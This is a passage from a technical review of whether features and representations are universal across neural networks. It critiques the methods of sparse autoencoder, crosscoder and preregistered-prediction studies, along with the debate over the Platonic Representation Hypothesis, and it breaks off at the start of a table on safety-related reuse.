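Backup features can also make an important feature look unnecessary. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated latents tied to a single word in six language models. In 178 of 208 layer-by-layer tests, this lowered the model's score for that word significantly more than ablating control latents did. But other latents compensated much more in some cases than in others. When the researchers read a prediction directly from the ablated layer, the word kept roughly its former rank for 96 to 98 percent of latents from the Llama Scope SAEs, compared with 62 to 71 percent for the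 Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 models. The two SAE collections were trained on different language models, so either the models or the SAEs could explain the difference. If a feature fails the necessity test in only one model, researchers should ablate it together with its closest neighbours before concluding that the models work differently.

Specificity is easy to overlook because a feature's label already suggests what it affects. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested latents in Pythia models that were strongly associated with a particular next token. A latent passed if ablating it increased the model's loss on that token significantly more than elsewhere. Only 45 percent passed, compared with 0.5 percent of equally active control latents. The association was therefore informative, but the test found no specific effect for more than half of the latents, though some of their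 effects may have been too small to detect. With enough data, even a tiny difference becomes significant, so a plan also needs a minimum effect size.

Inserted activity needs a specificity test too. Hoang and colleagues use the RAVEL benchmark, in which researchers transfer information about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris. The model should now place Paris in Japan, but its answers about other attributes of Paris, such as the local language, should stay the same.

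Two features can meet all three conditions in both models and still have different effects on individual prompts. So a claim that they do the same work also needs a comparison like Li's, with a limit on how much the two changes may differ on the same inputs.

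## What happened when researchers fixed their criteria in advance?

Mahale's multiverse analysis, Karl Li's ablation bound and Bugaud's Predict-Intervene-Validate pipeline used criteria fixed in advance. Four other studies from 2026 show how such plans can work out. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, Jordan McCann set four numerical thresholds for explaining a small network. A forum post reports predictions, made before training, about what small transformers would represent. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, predicted which grammatical rules a language model would keep. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, predicted how larger models decide between a plus and a minus sign.

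| Study | Who did it | Models | Does it test universality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Polymorphism Is Rotation* | One independent researcher | Small transformers with 104,448 parameters, and nine Pythia seeds with about 70 million | Yes, across seeds, but its best-known result came after the thresholds |
| Forum study | One author, with heavy use of AI for the code | Transformers with 0.27 to 13 million parameters | No, it tests a theory of what networks represent |
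| Li and Sreedhar | Two researchers at Harvard | 11.5 million parameters, plus public models with up to 1.4 billion | Partly, by checking whether a behaviour recurs in public models |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Three researchers at two universities | Five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters | Partly, because it asks similar questions of five models, but it holds out problems and not models |

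### Thresholds that could not fail

McCann trained a two-layer transformer to read strings of brackets. At each position, it had to report the current symbol, how deeply the brackets were nested and whether the string was still valid. McCann planned to write a full specification of the network's method and test it against four thresholds, or "bars". The table shows the results for the first seed, on which the specification was based, and for four other seeds compared with it.

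| Bar | What it measures | Threshold | First seed | Other four seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | KL divergence, a measure of how far the network's output probabilities are from the specification's | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Three passed |
| Parametric | Largest mean squared difference in any weight matrix, after alignment | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.264 to 0.298, all failed |
| Causal | Correlation between predicted and measured effects of replacing a component's activity | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69, all failed |
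| Predictive | Correlation between predicted and measured harm from ablating a component | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | Same numbers as the causal bar |

On the first seed, the network could not fail the parametric, causal or predictive bar. McCann had planned to compile the specification from a hand-written program, but instead used the trained network itself, with notes on what each part does, so the weights matched perfectly.

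For the causal bar, McCann first predicted each component's effect with attribution patching, which extrapolates from a gradient. The correlations on the five seeds ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, so every seed would have failed. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient over many small steps between a component's average activity and its actual activity. Mathematically, this sum equals the measured effect, apart from a small error from the step size. McCann acknowledges that a correlation near 1 therefore shows only that the calculation works.

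The paper calls a change to the training penalty the project's "one deviation" from an earlier position piece, but elsewhere it mentions the new specification, the new predictor and a test set a tenth of the planned size. It also gives no date or commit for the position piece, so readers can't check when McCann set the thresholds.

One way to find thresholds like these is to test them on something known to be wrong. McCann built a decoy by damaging the output weights for nesting depth, which made the behavioural score about 977 times worse. But the decoy would still pass the causal and predictive thresholds if McCann applied them in the same way, because the prediction and the measurement would both come from the damaged network.

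The first seed could fail only the behavioural bar, and it did, by a factor of 1.74. McCann's forum account, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), says the specification "passes" at this score, although the same sentence reports that it missed the threshold. All five seeds failed when McCann tested them this way, by factors of up to 4.4. For this bar, McCann compared the network's outputs with the correct answers, which makes the KL divergence the same as ordinary test loss. It therefore measures how confidently the network solves the task and doesn't test whether anyone understands the network's method.

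The comparisons across seeds were real tests. Most of the other networks gave nearly the same outputs as the first, but their weights differed and the first network's component effects predicted theirs poorly, even though all five networks shared the same frozen input and output weights. However, each correlation covers only ten components, and the causal and predictive bars ended up being the same measurement. The parametric bar is also too strict for a claim about features, because networks with different weights can share features.

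### A rotation fitted after the thresholds failed

These failures led McCann to hypothesize that separately trained networks represent the same features in rotated coordinates. None of the four thresholds tested this hypothesis. McCann trained SAEs on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, then applied one network's SAE to another's activations. The score was explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. Across the layers of the Pythia models, the average score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75.

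McCann then fitted a rotation between each pair of networks:

*R* = argmin ‖*A*ₙ*O* − *A*₀‖, over all orthogonal matrices *O*

Here *A*₀ and *A*ₙ hold the two networks' activations on the same text, with the averages subtracted. An orthogonal matrix can rotate or reflect the activations but can't stretch them. With the rotation, the scores rose to 0.85–0.99 on Pythia and 0.976–0.990 inside the small transformers.

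This result is useful for anyone who wants to reuse an SAE, but good reconstruction is weak evidence of shared features. In the small transformers, an SAE also scored 0.94 to 0.98 when reconstructing random noise with the same averages and covariances as the real activations. McCann used this baseline to show how badly SAEs transfer without the rotation, but it also shows that matching these statistics is enough for a high score.

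The latents' activity is better evidence. McCann ran the same text through two Pythia models and compared each latent's activity on the two sets of activations. The average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08, depending on the layer, before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. After the rotation, 15 to 51 percent of latents had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation recovers a partial correspondence, so McCann's conclusion that SAE features are "universal up to rotation" is too strong.

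McCann also claims that the rotations are uniformly random. The distance between *R* and the identity matrix averaged 31.99 on Pythia, close to the √(2 × 512) = 32 expected for a random rotation. The eigenvalues of *R* were spread evenly around a circle, which is also expected. The claim is plausible because the networks started from independent random weights, but a very orderly matrix can pass both tests. For example, a matrix that shifts each of the 512 coordinates one place along, and moves the last one to the front, is at a distance of exactly 32 and has perfectly evenly spaced eigenvalues. A separate check ruled out simple reorderings like this one, but not all orderly matrices.

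In the forum account, McCann says that the rotation hypothesis would be refuted by a pair of large models for which the rotated SAE does no better than the unrotated one. This result is very unlikely because the fitting procedure finds the rotation that brings the activations closest together, and it can leave them unrotated if that fits best. A stricter test would require the rotated SAE to beat the score for matched noise on text not used to fit the rotation.

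The paper also lists as "confirmed qualitatively" a prediction that steering vectors (directions that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour) will transfer between models after the rotation. But McCann tested the vectors only without the rotation, and they transferred badly.

### Do the decoder directions really match?

McCann reports that the SAEs' decoder directions matched without rotation. In the middle layers of Pythia, at least 99 percent of latents had a counterpart in the other model's SAE with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. McCann concludes that the decoders align while the encoders read from rotated coordinates.

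These findings are hard to reconcile. If two networks' coordinates differ by a random rotation, one network's decoder directions should be random relative to the other's. With 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, the size of the smaller Pythia SAEs, the average cosine between a decoder direction and its best match would be about 0.16.

The most likely explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights and stayed close to them, but McCann doesn't say whether they did. The Pythia SAEs had only 65,536 tokens for training and evaluation, whereas the smallest training set in Ghosh and colleagues' comparison had 5 million. With so little data, the decoders may not have moved far from their starting points, although many passes over the same text could still have changed them.

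The match is also suspiciously good compared with other work. When Paulo and Belrose compared two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, the SAEs shared only 30 percent of their latents, though under a stricter rule. Paulo and Belrose also found more sharing in smaller models and smaller SAEs, which may explain part of the difference. But size can't explain why directions in unrelated coordinates would match.

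Comparing the order of the latents would be a quick way to check whether two SAEs started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose point out that SAEs with different starting weights should learn their features in different orders, even if they learn the same ones. If latents with the same number usually match, such as latent 17 in one SAE and latent 17 in the other, they almost certainly started from the same weights.

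The deciding control is to train SAEs both with and without shared starting weights. When the starting weights differ, researchers could count how often each latent reappears across SAE seeds, as Gerasimov and colleagues did. In the table, this design is extended to two networks.

| | SAEs start from the same weights | SAEs start from different weights |
|---|---|---|
| Same network | Agreement from shared features and shared starting weights | Agreement from shared features alone |
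| Different networks | About 0.9 again, if McCann's SAEs shared their starting weights | The deciding result: near 0.16 if shared weights caused the match, near 0.9 if the directions really align |

If the deciding result stayed near 0.9, researchers would need to rethink the claim that the coordinates differ by a random rotation. If it fell to 0.16, they could rotate one set of decoder directions by *R* and compare the two sets again. Features that two networks share up to a rotation should then match well above chance.

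### Revising a claim after a failed prediction

The forum study started from the strict rule that a transformer's residual stream contains a feature if and only if the network needs it to predict the next token. Before training the networks, the researcher saved predictions about two new kinds of data in a public code repository. The test used a probe, a small classifier used to detect a feature in a network's activations. A feature would count as absent if the probe was at most 0.10 more accurate on the trained network than on an untrained one.

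The first kind of data was paths through mazes. Predicting the next step requires the current position and the goal but not the starting cell, so the author predicted that the starting cell would be absent. The gap was 0.152, so the prediction failed.

The author then weakened the rule. Under the new version, attention also carries forward some information from distinctive positions in the input, whether or not the network needs it. Information that the network would have to compute but doesn't need should still be absent.

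The author tested this on records of visits to a website, again saving the predictions in advance. The author predicted that the size of the first request would be carried forward, and the gap of 0.168 supported this. A running count of large responses was predicted to be absent, but the gap was 0.29. That gap was still 0.22 after controlling for position in the sequence, a check the author added after seeing the result. The author gave up the broader theory, kept only the claim about carrying information forward, and gave that claim a roughly 40 percent chance of surviving the next serious test.

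Weakening a claim is reasonable if researchers then test the new version on new data. The dated predictions let readers follow each change, but the author's count is too generous. The author credits the surviving claim with two successes, but one of them is the maze result that suggested the claim. The summary also lists only two failed predictions, while the discussion includes a third, about distances in the maze.

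A failed prediction can also become a study's main finding. Li and Sreedhar tracked how a small model trained on web text handled the rule that "Sue cried because" should continue with "she". The model followed the rule on 94 percent of test items by training step 925 but on almost none by step 3,500, although the training text still contained evidence for it. Li and Sreedhar attribute the decline to the model's growing general preference for "he".

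Li and Sreedhar predicted that enough evidence for the rule would restore it, but it didn't, even at three times the level that preserved the rule in models trained on simple stories. One objection was that some of the evidence had come too late in training. Before testing this, they recorded a dated amendment. They then concentrated the evidence early in training, and the rule still didn't recover in any of the three seeds. Their conclusion that such rules are easier to destroy than to restore therefore rests partly on a failed prediction.

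### Unscoreable results and validity checks

Li and Sreedhar list 42 predictions, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. They had also named seven falsifiers (results that would refute a larger claim), and two of these occurred.

A prediction was unscoreable if the experiment failed a validity check fixed in advance. For example, a measure comparing the model's scores for "she" and "he" counted only in runs where "she" had led by a set margin at some point in training, because otherwise the model had not learned a rule that it could lose. Another check required that edits to the training text leave unrelated grammatical rules intact.

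When the researchers changed 64.5 percent of the supporting examples of "she" to "he", the model lost the rule in all three seeds, as they had predicted. But in two seeds it also lost the ability to choose between "a" and "an", so under this second check they marked both predictions for that experiment as unscoreable instead of as passes.

Validity checks could also hide failures, so readers need a pass rate that includes unscoreable predictions in the total. Li and Sreedhar reported results in which 65 percent of scored predictions passed, or 52 percent of all predictions.

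The forum study had weaker checks. For four of its seven kinds of data, the author confirmed that the network had learned the task, for instance by counting legal moves in Othello. For the mazes and website records, the author had only a general measure of how well the network predicted the next token. On the website records, this measure was nearly the same for real and shuffled data, so it doesn't show that the network had learned the order of requests.

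A falsifier can also be too lenient. Li and Sreedhar's theory ranked rules by how much evidence in the training text supported them. Both of its predictions failed, but the falsifier required an almost complete reversal of the ranking, so the theory did not count as refuted.

Their best safeguard is a set of 18 unexamined training runs, which use the same settings with three new seeds. They have registered two predictions about these runs and will score those predictions once. Until then, all results from their own models come from seeds they call exploratory.

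The results on public models are more relevant to universality. In Pythia models of five sizes, the pronoun rule appeared early in training, and smaller models lost more of it, as Li and Sreedhar had predicted. Two of their four predictions about public models passed and two failed, one by only 0.008. These results are evidence that a behaviour recurs in models from other developers, but not that the models share a feature or circuit behind it.

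### What a pass rate adds up

The total of 42 counts one part of a larger prediction separately. That part passed, but the larger prediction failed. Without the separate count, 21 of 33 scored predictions passed instead of 22 of 34. The difference is small, but a plan should state what counts as one prediction.

Agarwal and colleagues report that 23 of 29 predictions passed, five narrowly missed and one clearly missed. They studied calculations in which a model writes one wrong sign and does the rest correctly. For each of five models, they used an initial set of problems to choose layers, a "minus" direction in the activations and thresholds for six predictions. They saved these plans before testing them on new problems. The thirtieth prediction has no score because they withdrew its threshold before taking any measurements.

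The 23 passes include a steering test on Llama that the researchers label exploratory because they added it after freezing the plan. The rules for near-misses also differed between models. Phi and Mistral each passed a timing test on one type of problem and narrowly missed it on the other. Phi's result counts as a pass and Mistral's as a near-miss, because Phi's plan had a rule for combining the two. A predicted ordering was reversed at the main layers in both Gemma and Qwen, but this counted as a near-miss for Gemma and a miss for Qwen.

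The paper is also inconsistent about which layers the researchers chose in advance for Gemma. The main text names layers 58 and 60. An appendix names layers 55 and 58, and explains that 58 and 60 were identified later, using the new problems. The researchers deserve credit for scoring the original layers, which produced four of the five near-misses, but readers have to compare the two passages to learn which results tested the original choice.

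The thresholds differ most in the steering test, where the researchers subtracted the minus direction and counted how often the model wrote a different sign.

| Model | Required share of signs changed | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | At least 5% | 27.3% | Pass |
| Mistral-Small-24B | At least 20% on determinants | 57.5% | Pass |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None set | 43.6% | Pass (exploratory) |
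| Qwen-2.5-72B | None set | 24.0% | Pass |
| Phi-4-14B | At most 10% | 4.1% | Pass |

All five models passed, but Phi passed because the researchers had correctly predicted that steering would hardly work on it. Separate thresholds are a fair way to test how well the researchers could predict each model's behaviour on new problems, but passing them doesn't show that the models share a mechanism, because a pass meant different things in different models.

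With a single 20 percent threshold, four of the five models would have passed. Even if the five were independent draws from a larger population of models, this result would give a lower bound of only 34 percent on the share of that population that would pass. The threshold was also chosen after seeing the results, so a proper test would need to apply it to new models.

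## What would make a claim of non-universality convincing?

When researchers look for a feature in a second network and don't find it, either the network lacks the feature or the search missed it. Misses are common even within one network. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on Llama 3 8B, and 70 percent of the latents had no match. To show that a feature is absent, researchers first have to show that their method would probably have found it if it were there.

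### What a miss is worth

A positive control tests the method on a case where the feature is known to be present. Researchers can plant a feature in both networks, or use features that causal tests have already confirmed in both. The method's detection rate is the share of these features that it finds.

Ognev and colleagues ran a control like this for their method of training one SAE on several models. They generated three synthetic models, with 256, 192 and 128 dimensions, from 512 planted concepts. The SAE recovered the concepts just as well when each latent had to stand for the same concept in every model as when latents could be matched separately for each model. Recovery fell sharply in a control without shared concepts. SAEs trained on one model at a time did worse than the joint SAE, especially on the narrowest model. A team that trained separate SAEs could therefore wrongly conclude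 that a small model lacks certain features.

Suppose a method finds 80 percent of the features known to be shared and never reports a false match. If the second network has a feature, the search misses it 20 percent of the time. If the network lacks the feature, the search always comes back empty. A miss is therefore five times as likely when the feature is absent, so it multiplies the odds of absence by five. In general,

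odds after a miss = odds before × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *d*)

where *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the chance of a false match when the feature is absent. The table assumes that *f* is zero.

| Chance of absence before the search | After a miss, *d* = 30% | After a miss, *d* = 80% | After a miss, *d* = 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 36% | 85% |
| 50% | 59% | 83% | 98% |

How convincing a failed search is depends heavily on how likely the feature or circuit was to be present in the first place. Induction heads appear in so many language models that a new model probably has them too. If the chance that they were absent was 10 percent before the search, and a method that detects them 80 percent of the time finds none, there is still a 64 percent chance that they are present.

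A second miss would multiply the odds of absence by five again only if the two searches failed independently, and they often don't. Among the SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the others on average, but that average covers both the stable half of the latents and about a tenth that reappeared in at most 5 percent of the other SAEs. One miss in a new network multiplies the odds of absence by 20 for a latent that reappears 95 percent of the time, while ten misses in a row multiply them by only 1.7 for a latent that reappears 5 percent of the time. Researchers should therefore measure the detection rate for the feature they say is missing, by searching for it in fresh SAEs trained on the original network.

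### Upper bounds and equivalence tests

Researchers can also use the detection rate to correct claims about how much two networks share. If a method with no false matches finds counterparts for 60 percent of features and has a detection rate of 80 percent, the best estimate of the true share is 60/80, or 75 percent.

Nine passes gave a lower bound of 72 percent on the share of networks in a population that have the feature. By the same formula, nine failures give an upper bound of 28 percent, assuming the search never misses the feature. If the search detects the feature in only 80 percent of the networks that have it, the bound rises to 28/0.8, or about 35 percent. Nine failures would still rule out the claim that most networks in the population have the feature, but not the claim that a third do.

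Non-universality sometimes means that two networks share no more features or circuits than chance would produce. A nonsignificant result doesn't establish this, because a small enough study will produce one even if the networks share more. An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference from chance is small. Researchers state the smallest difference they would care about, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies inside that margin. They usually use the 90 percent interval, which limits the error on each side to 5 percent.

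For example, a team might decide that a latent match rate less than 5 percentage points above the null baseline is negligible. If the interval for the difference runs from 0 to 4 points, the team can claim that any sharing is negligible. If it runs from −4 to 8, the difference isn't significant, but the study is inconclusive. The margin also depends on the detection rate. If the method detects only 30 percent of shared features, 5 points of extra matches could correspond to about 17 points of shared features.

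### Crosscoders can label shared features as exclusive

A crosscoder is an SAE trained jointly on two models. It computes one set of latent activations for each input, but each latent has two decoder directions, one for each model. If a latent's direction has almost no length in one model, the latent appears to be exclusive to the other. Crosscoders are therefore a natural tool for claims of non-universality, but training can also shorten a direction for reasons other than exclusivity.

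Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared Google's Gemma 2 2B with a version trained further for conversation. The original type of crosscoder adds a penalty for each latent *j*,

*f*ⱼ(*x*) (‖*d*ⱼ base‖ + ‖*d*ⱼ chat‖)

where *f*ⱼ(*x*) is the latent's activity and the other terms are the lengths of its two directions. If a feature is present but weak in the base model, the penalty can push its base direction all the way to zero. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage. The penalty also can't tell one shared latent from two separate ones. With an activity of 1 and directions of length 1, a shared latent costs 2, and so does a chat-only latent paired with a base-only latent that is active on the same inputs. The second arrangement makes a shared feature look like two exclusive ones, which they call Latent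 Decoupling.

To detect these errors, they took each supposedly chat-only latent and found the multiple of its chat direction that best explained the base model's activations. Dividing this by the best multiple for the chat model gives a ratio near 0 if the latent is specific to the chat model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. They calculated the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error, because decoupling leaves the feature in the reconstruction and shrinkage leaves it in the error. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed the test.

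A different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, largely fixed the problem. It keeps a fixed number of latents active across a batch of inputs, so two latents for one feature use up two places. To test what the latents did, Minder and colleagues added the half that looked most chat-specific by decoder length to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. For the first few words of a response, this closed 50 percent of the gap between the models' predictions, compared with 6 percent for the other half. In the original crosscoder, decoder length didn't pick out the more useful half. Even the BatchTopK crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different contexts.

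Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended the method to models with different architectures and tested it on data with known answers. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions. Two toy models, A and B, shared 1,946 of these concepts, and each had 51 that the other lacked. To imitate a difference in architecture, they applied a random transformation to model B's directions. They counted a concept as recovered if its cosine similarity with a latent was above 0.8.

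The researchers compared the standard crosscoder with a new type, which reserves some latents for each model and fixes their directions in the other model at zero. The new type recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model, especially when it had fewer latents than there were concepts. But it usually produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts labelled as exclusive or latents that matched no concept. All the crosscoders learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, so stopping early would make two models look more alike.

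Shared concepts are so much more common that even a small error rate can make many "exclusive" findings wrong. If a method found all 102 exclusive concepts but mislabelled 5 percent of the 1,946 shared ones, about 97 of its 199 "exclusive" findings would be wrong. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept extra false positives because missing a dangerous feature in a safety audit is worse than investigating a harmless one. For a claim of non-universality, a false positive is worse than a miss, because it would make the claim wrong.

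They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They reserved 5 percent of the crosscoder's 131,072 latents for each model, so each model would have about 6,554 "exclusive" latents however similar the two were. The number of exclusive latents is therefore not evidence that the models differ.

Individual latents were tested by fitting a linear map between Qwen and Llama, using it to carry a latent's direction from one model to the other, and steering each model with its own version of that direction. A language model rated how similar the effects were. A latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, found in Qwen, and one for American exceptionalism, found in Llama, both received the highest exclusivity score. The Qwen latent appeared in all three training runs of the crosscoder, and the Llama latent appeared in two.

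But a transfer can also fail because the map is poor. Another top-scoring latent made Llama write about floating islands, while its translated version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen can presumably write about floating islands. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that "exclusive" describes a representation, here a direction that has no linear counterpart in the other model, and not a concept the other model lacks.

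Crosscoders may also make the opposite error and class features as shared when they are not. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared a standard language model with a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared although their directions in the two models had a cosine near zero, and the researchers concluded that it overestimated what the models had in common. Their improved version still classed 18,940 latents as shared, compared with 3,226 exclusive to the standard model and 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts. Some of the shared latents had almost exactly opposite directions in the two models.

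An overestimate is plausible, because the crosscoder's training rewards latents that help reconstruct both models. But the cosines are weak evidence of an overestimate, because the two models were trained separately and don't share coordinates. A test with planted concepts would show how many of the 18,940 labels to believe.

### One feature in several latents

A search can also miss a feature because the second network's SAE splits it into several latents. Ognev and colleagues found two latents for the word "United" in a single SAE. Suppose network A's SAE has one "United" latent, while network B's has one for country names and another for company names. If each of B's latents covers half of the cases and all activations are equally strong, each has an activation similarity of 0.71 with A's latent. With an even split into *k* latents that are never active together, the similarity is 1/√*k*,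 so three latents would each score 0.58 and fail a threshold of 0.7, even though their sum would score 1.

Before reporting that a feature is absent from a second network, researchers should try to predict its activity from a weighted combination of that network's latents. As with a fitted map between networks, they should test the prediction on separate texts and use an untrained network as a baseline.

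Sometimes there is no particular latent to find. If a network's activations vary within a plane, many pairs of directions can describe that plane, and SAEs trained with different seeds may learn different pairs. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The latents that rarely reappeared had an effective number of dimensions that was 59 to 65 percent of the total, compared with about 80 percent for the stable latents. The main directions of one SAE's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents of another.

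They reproduced the effect with planted features. In a 32-dimensional space, they created 80 features with generic directions and 20 confined to one plane. SAEs with different seeds almost always recovered the 80 generic features. A typical feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but in further tests the SAEs' versions of the shared region overlapped more than chance would predict. Someone who compared latents one by one would have reported most of the 20 as not shared, although every SAE had trained on the same 20.

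Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation may not cover every unstable latent in a real model. The subspaces in GPT-2 are also large. A random subspace with 60 percent of the dimensions would contain, on average, 60 percent of a random direction's squared length, so high overlap is meaningful only if it clearly exceeds that level. To measure overlap between networks, researchers would first have to align their coordinates, for instance with a rotation like McCann's.

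With longer training, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. Removing unstable latents harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though four times as many were removed because they are active less often. Two networks could therefore differ in many latents and still share most of what affects their output, so a claim of non-universality should include both the number of unmatched latents and how much they contribute to the output.

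### Do large models converge?

A dispute about whole networks shows how hard it is to interpret a missing effect. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared picture of reality, even when some models learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As part of their evidence, they gave image models a set of photographs and language models the captions, then measured how similarly the two kinds of model arranged the items.

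Two of the measures are central to the dispute. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is a local measure, the average share of an item's *k* closest neighbours that the two models have in common.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which model size can inflate similarity scores. CKA between unrelated representations rises with the number of dimensions, and larger models have more dimensions. Researchers also commonly compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper models have more chances to score well.

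Their correction is a null baseline made by shuffling the captions. They recalculate the highest score over all layers for each shuffle and find τ, the level that at most 5 percent of shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is

max(0, (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ))

where *s* is the score with the correct captions. The correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the overall geometry.

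They ran a positive control by planting a shared signal in synthetic data, and the calibrated scores detected it more often as it grew stronger. This shows the method can find similarity between two representations, but not that a calibrated maximum over layers preserves a real upward trend across models of increasing size, which is the effect that seemed to disappear.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the calibration itself can remove such a trend. For neighbour overlap among *m* items, the average score under shuffling is *k*/(*m* − 1), whatever the layer. For CKA, it is

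√(PR_A · PR_B) / (*m* − 1)

where PR is a layer's participation ratio, a measure of how many dimensions its activations effectively use. With 1,024 items, two layers that each use 100 dimensions score about 0.10 by chance, and two that use 400 score about 0.39. The threshold for a maximum over layers follows the layers with the highest chance scores, even if the best real match is somewhere else.

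Suppose a small model's best real score is 0.40 and its threshold is 0.20, which gives a calibrated score of 0.25. A larger model's best real score is 0.45, but a high-dimensional layer raises its threshold to 0.35, so its calibrated score is only 0.15. The calibrated score has fallen even though the raw score has risen and the layers that match best may have become more alike.

Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The trends below are average rank correlations between a language model's size and its highest CKA with each image model.

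| Family | Raw trend | Calibrated trend |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where raw CKA grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers with the original study's preprocessing, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

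Their own evidence has weaknesses. They used only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, and three models fall into any particular order by chance one time in six. They predicted that calibration would lower the Pythia trend by at least 0.10, but it didn't. They also predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its sign if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it dropped to −0.88, so calibrating the maximum can't be the whole explanation for that family.

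The local trend isn't reliable either, because it can reverse when the activations are preprocessed differently. For BLOOMZ models at middle depth, the trends after subtracting the chance level were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. The original study clipped extreme values before rescaling the activations to equal length. When Shi and colleagues skipped the clipping, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92.

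The number of items also affects the overlap score. With *k* fixed at 10, the median neighbour overlap between image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the set grew from 256 to 16,384 images. The test is stricter in a larger set because an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it. However, the overlap rose from about 2 times the level expected by chance to about 14 times.

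Neither side has shown that large models fail to converge globally. Gröger and colleagues report only little evidence of global convergence after calibration, and describe their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one. To claim that convergence is absent, researchers could fix the layers and preprocessing in advance and state the smallest trend that would matter. For example, they might treat a rise in calibrated CKA of less than 0.005 per doubling of model size as negligible, and require the trend's whole confidence interval to lie between −0.005 and 0.005. They should also check that the analysis detects a known increase in similarity between synthetic models.

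### A formal criterion, and a convincing negative result

Shi and colleagues argue that studies of the same models can conflict because they apply different criteria, and they define an alignment criterion as

*Q* = (*T*, Δ, ε; 𝒫)

*T* is the relation to compare, such as each item's nearest neighbours or all the distances between items. Δ measures how much two models disagree about *T*, and the criterion accepts the pair if Δ is at most ε. 𝒫 is the protocol, which covers preprocessing, combining scores from different layers, and calibration. One criterion is stronger than another if it accepts only pairs that the other also accepts, so two models can meet a weak criterion and fail a stronger one.

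The definition of reliable agreement applies this to training runs. If *p*_Q is the probability that two independently trained models meet criterion *Q*, agreement is reliable at level 1 − δ when

*p*_Q ≥ 1 − δ

In their experiments, Shi and colleagues called agreement reliable if the 95 percent lower bound on *p*_Q was above 0.9, unreliable if the upper bound was below 0.8, and undecided otherwise. Under this rule, a claim of non-universality needs its own evidence, beyond a failure to show reliable agreement.

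They applied the rule to linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. When they trained these by gradient descent without regularisation, none of the 48 pairs of runs at each finite amount of training data met any of the criteria for neighbours, distances and CKA. The upper bound on *p*_Q is therefore about 6 percent. With unlimited data, none of 500 pairs met any of these criteria.

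These failures are convincing because other runs met the same criteria. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, runs reliably agreed on all three criteria once the networks had at least 4,096 training examples. At those sizes, the unregularised runs also met a weaker criterion, which requires only that the two representations span the same subspace. The unregularised runs therefore reliably share a subspace but not the geometry inside it.

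Shi and colleagues' predictions did less well on image networks. They had predicted that runs without weight decay would not reliably agree on neighbours in a late internal representation, but with 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of runs did. They had also predicted that runs would disagree about neighbours as much in that representation as in the networks' outputs, and set a margin of 0.002 for the difference. The measured difference was about 0.002 under four training methods, so the confidence interval extended beyond the margin.

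## Which safety uses depend on universality, and what must each one test?

Universality matters in practice mainly because it could save researchers work. Naseem (2026) points out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* that if similar circuits appear in different models, researchers could apply findings from one model to the next and analyse each with far less effort. But findings can be applied to other models in several ways, and each depends on a different claim.

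### Four kinds of reuse

A safety team might apply a trained probe, a steering direction, an SAE or an SAE's labels from one model to another, or cite a circuit found in one model as evidence about another. The table lists the minimum that must be true for each kind of reuse to work.

| Reuse | Weakest universality it needs | Test on the new model | Cost of a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
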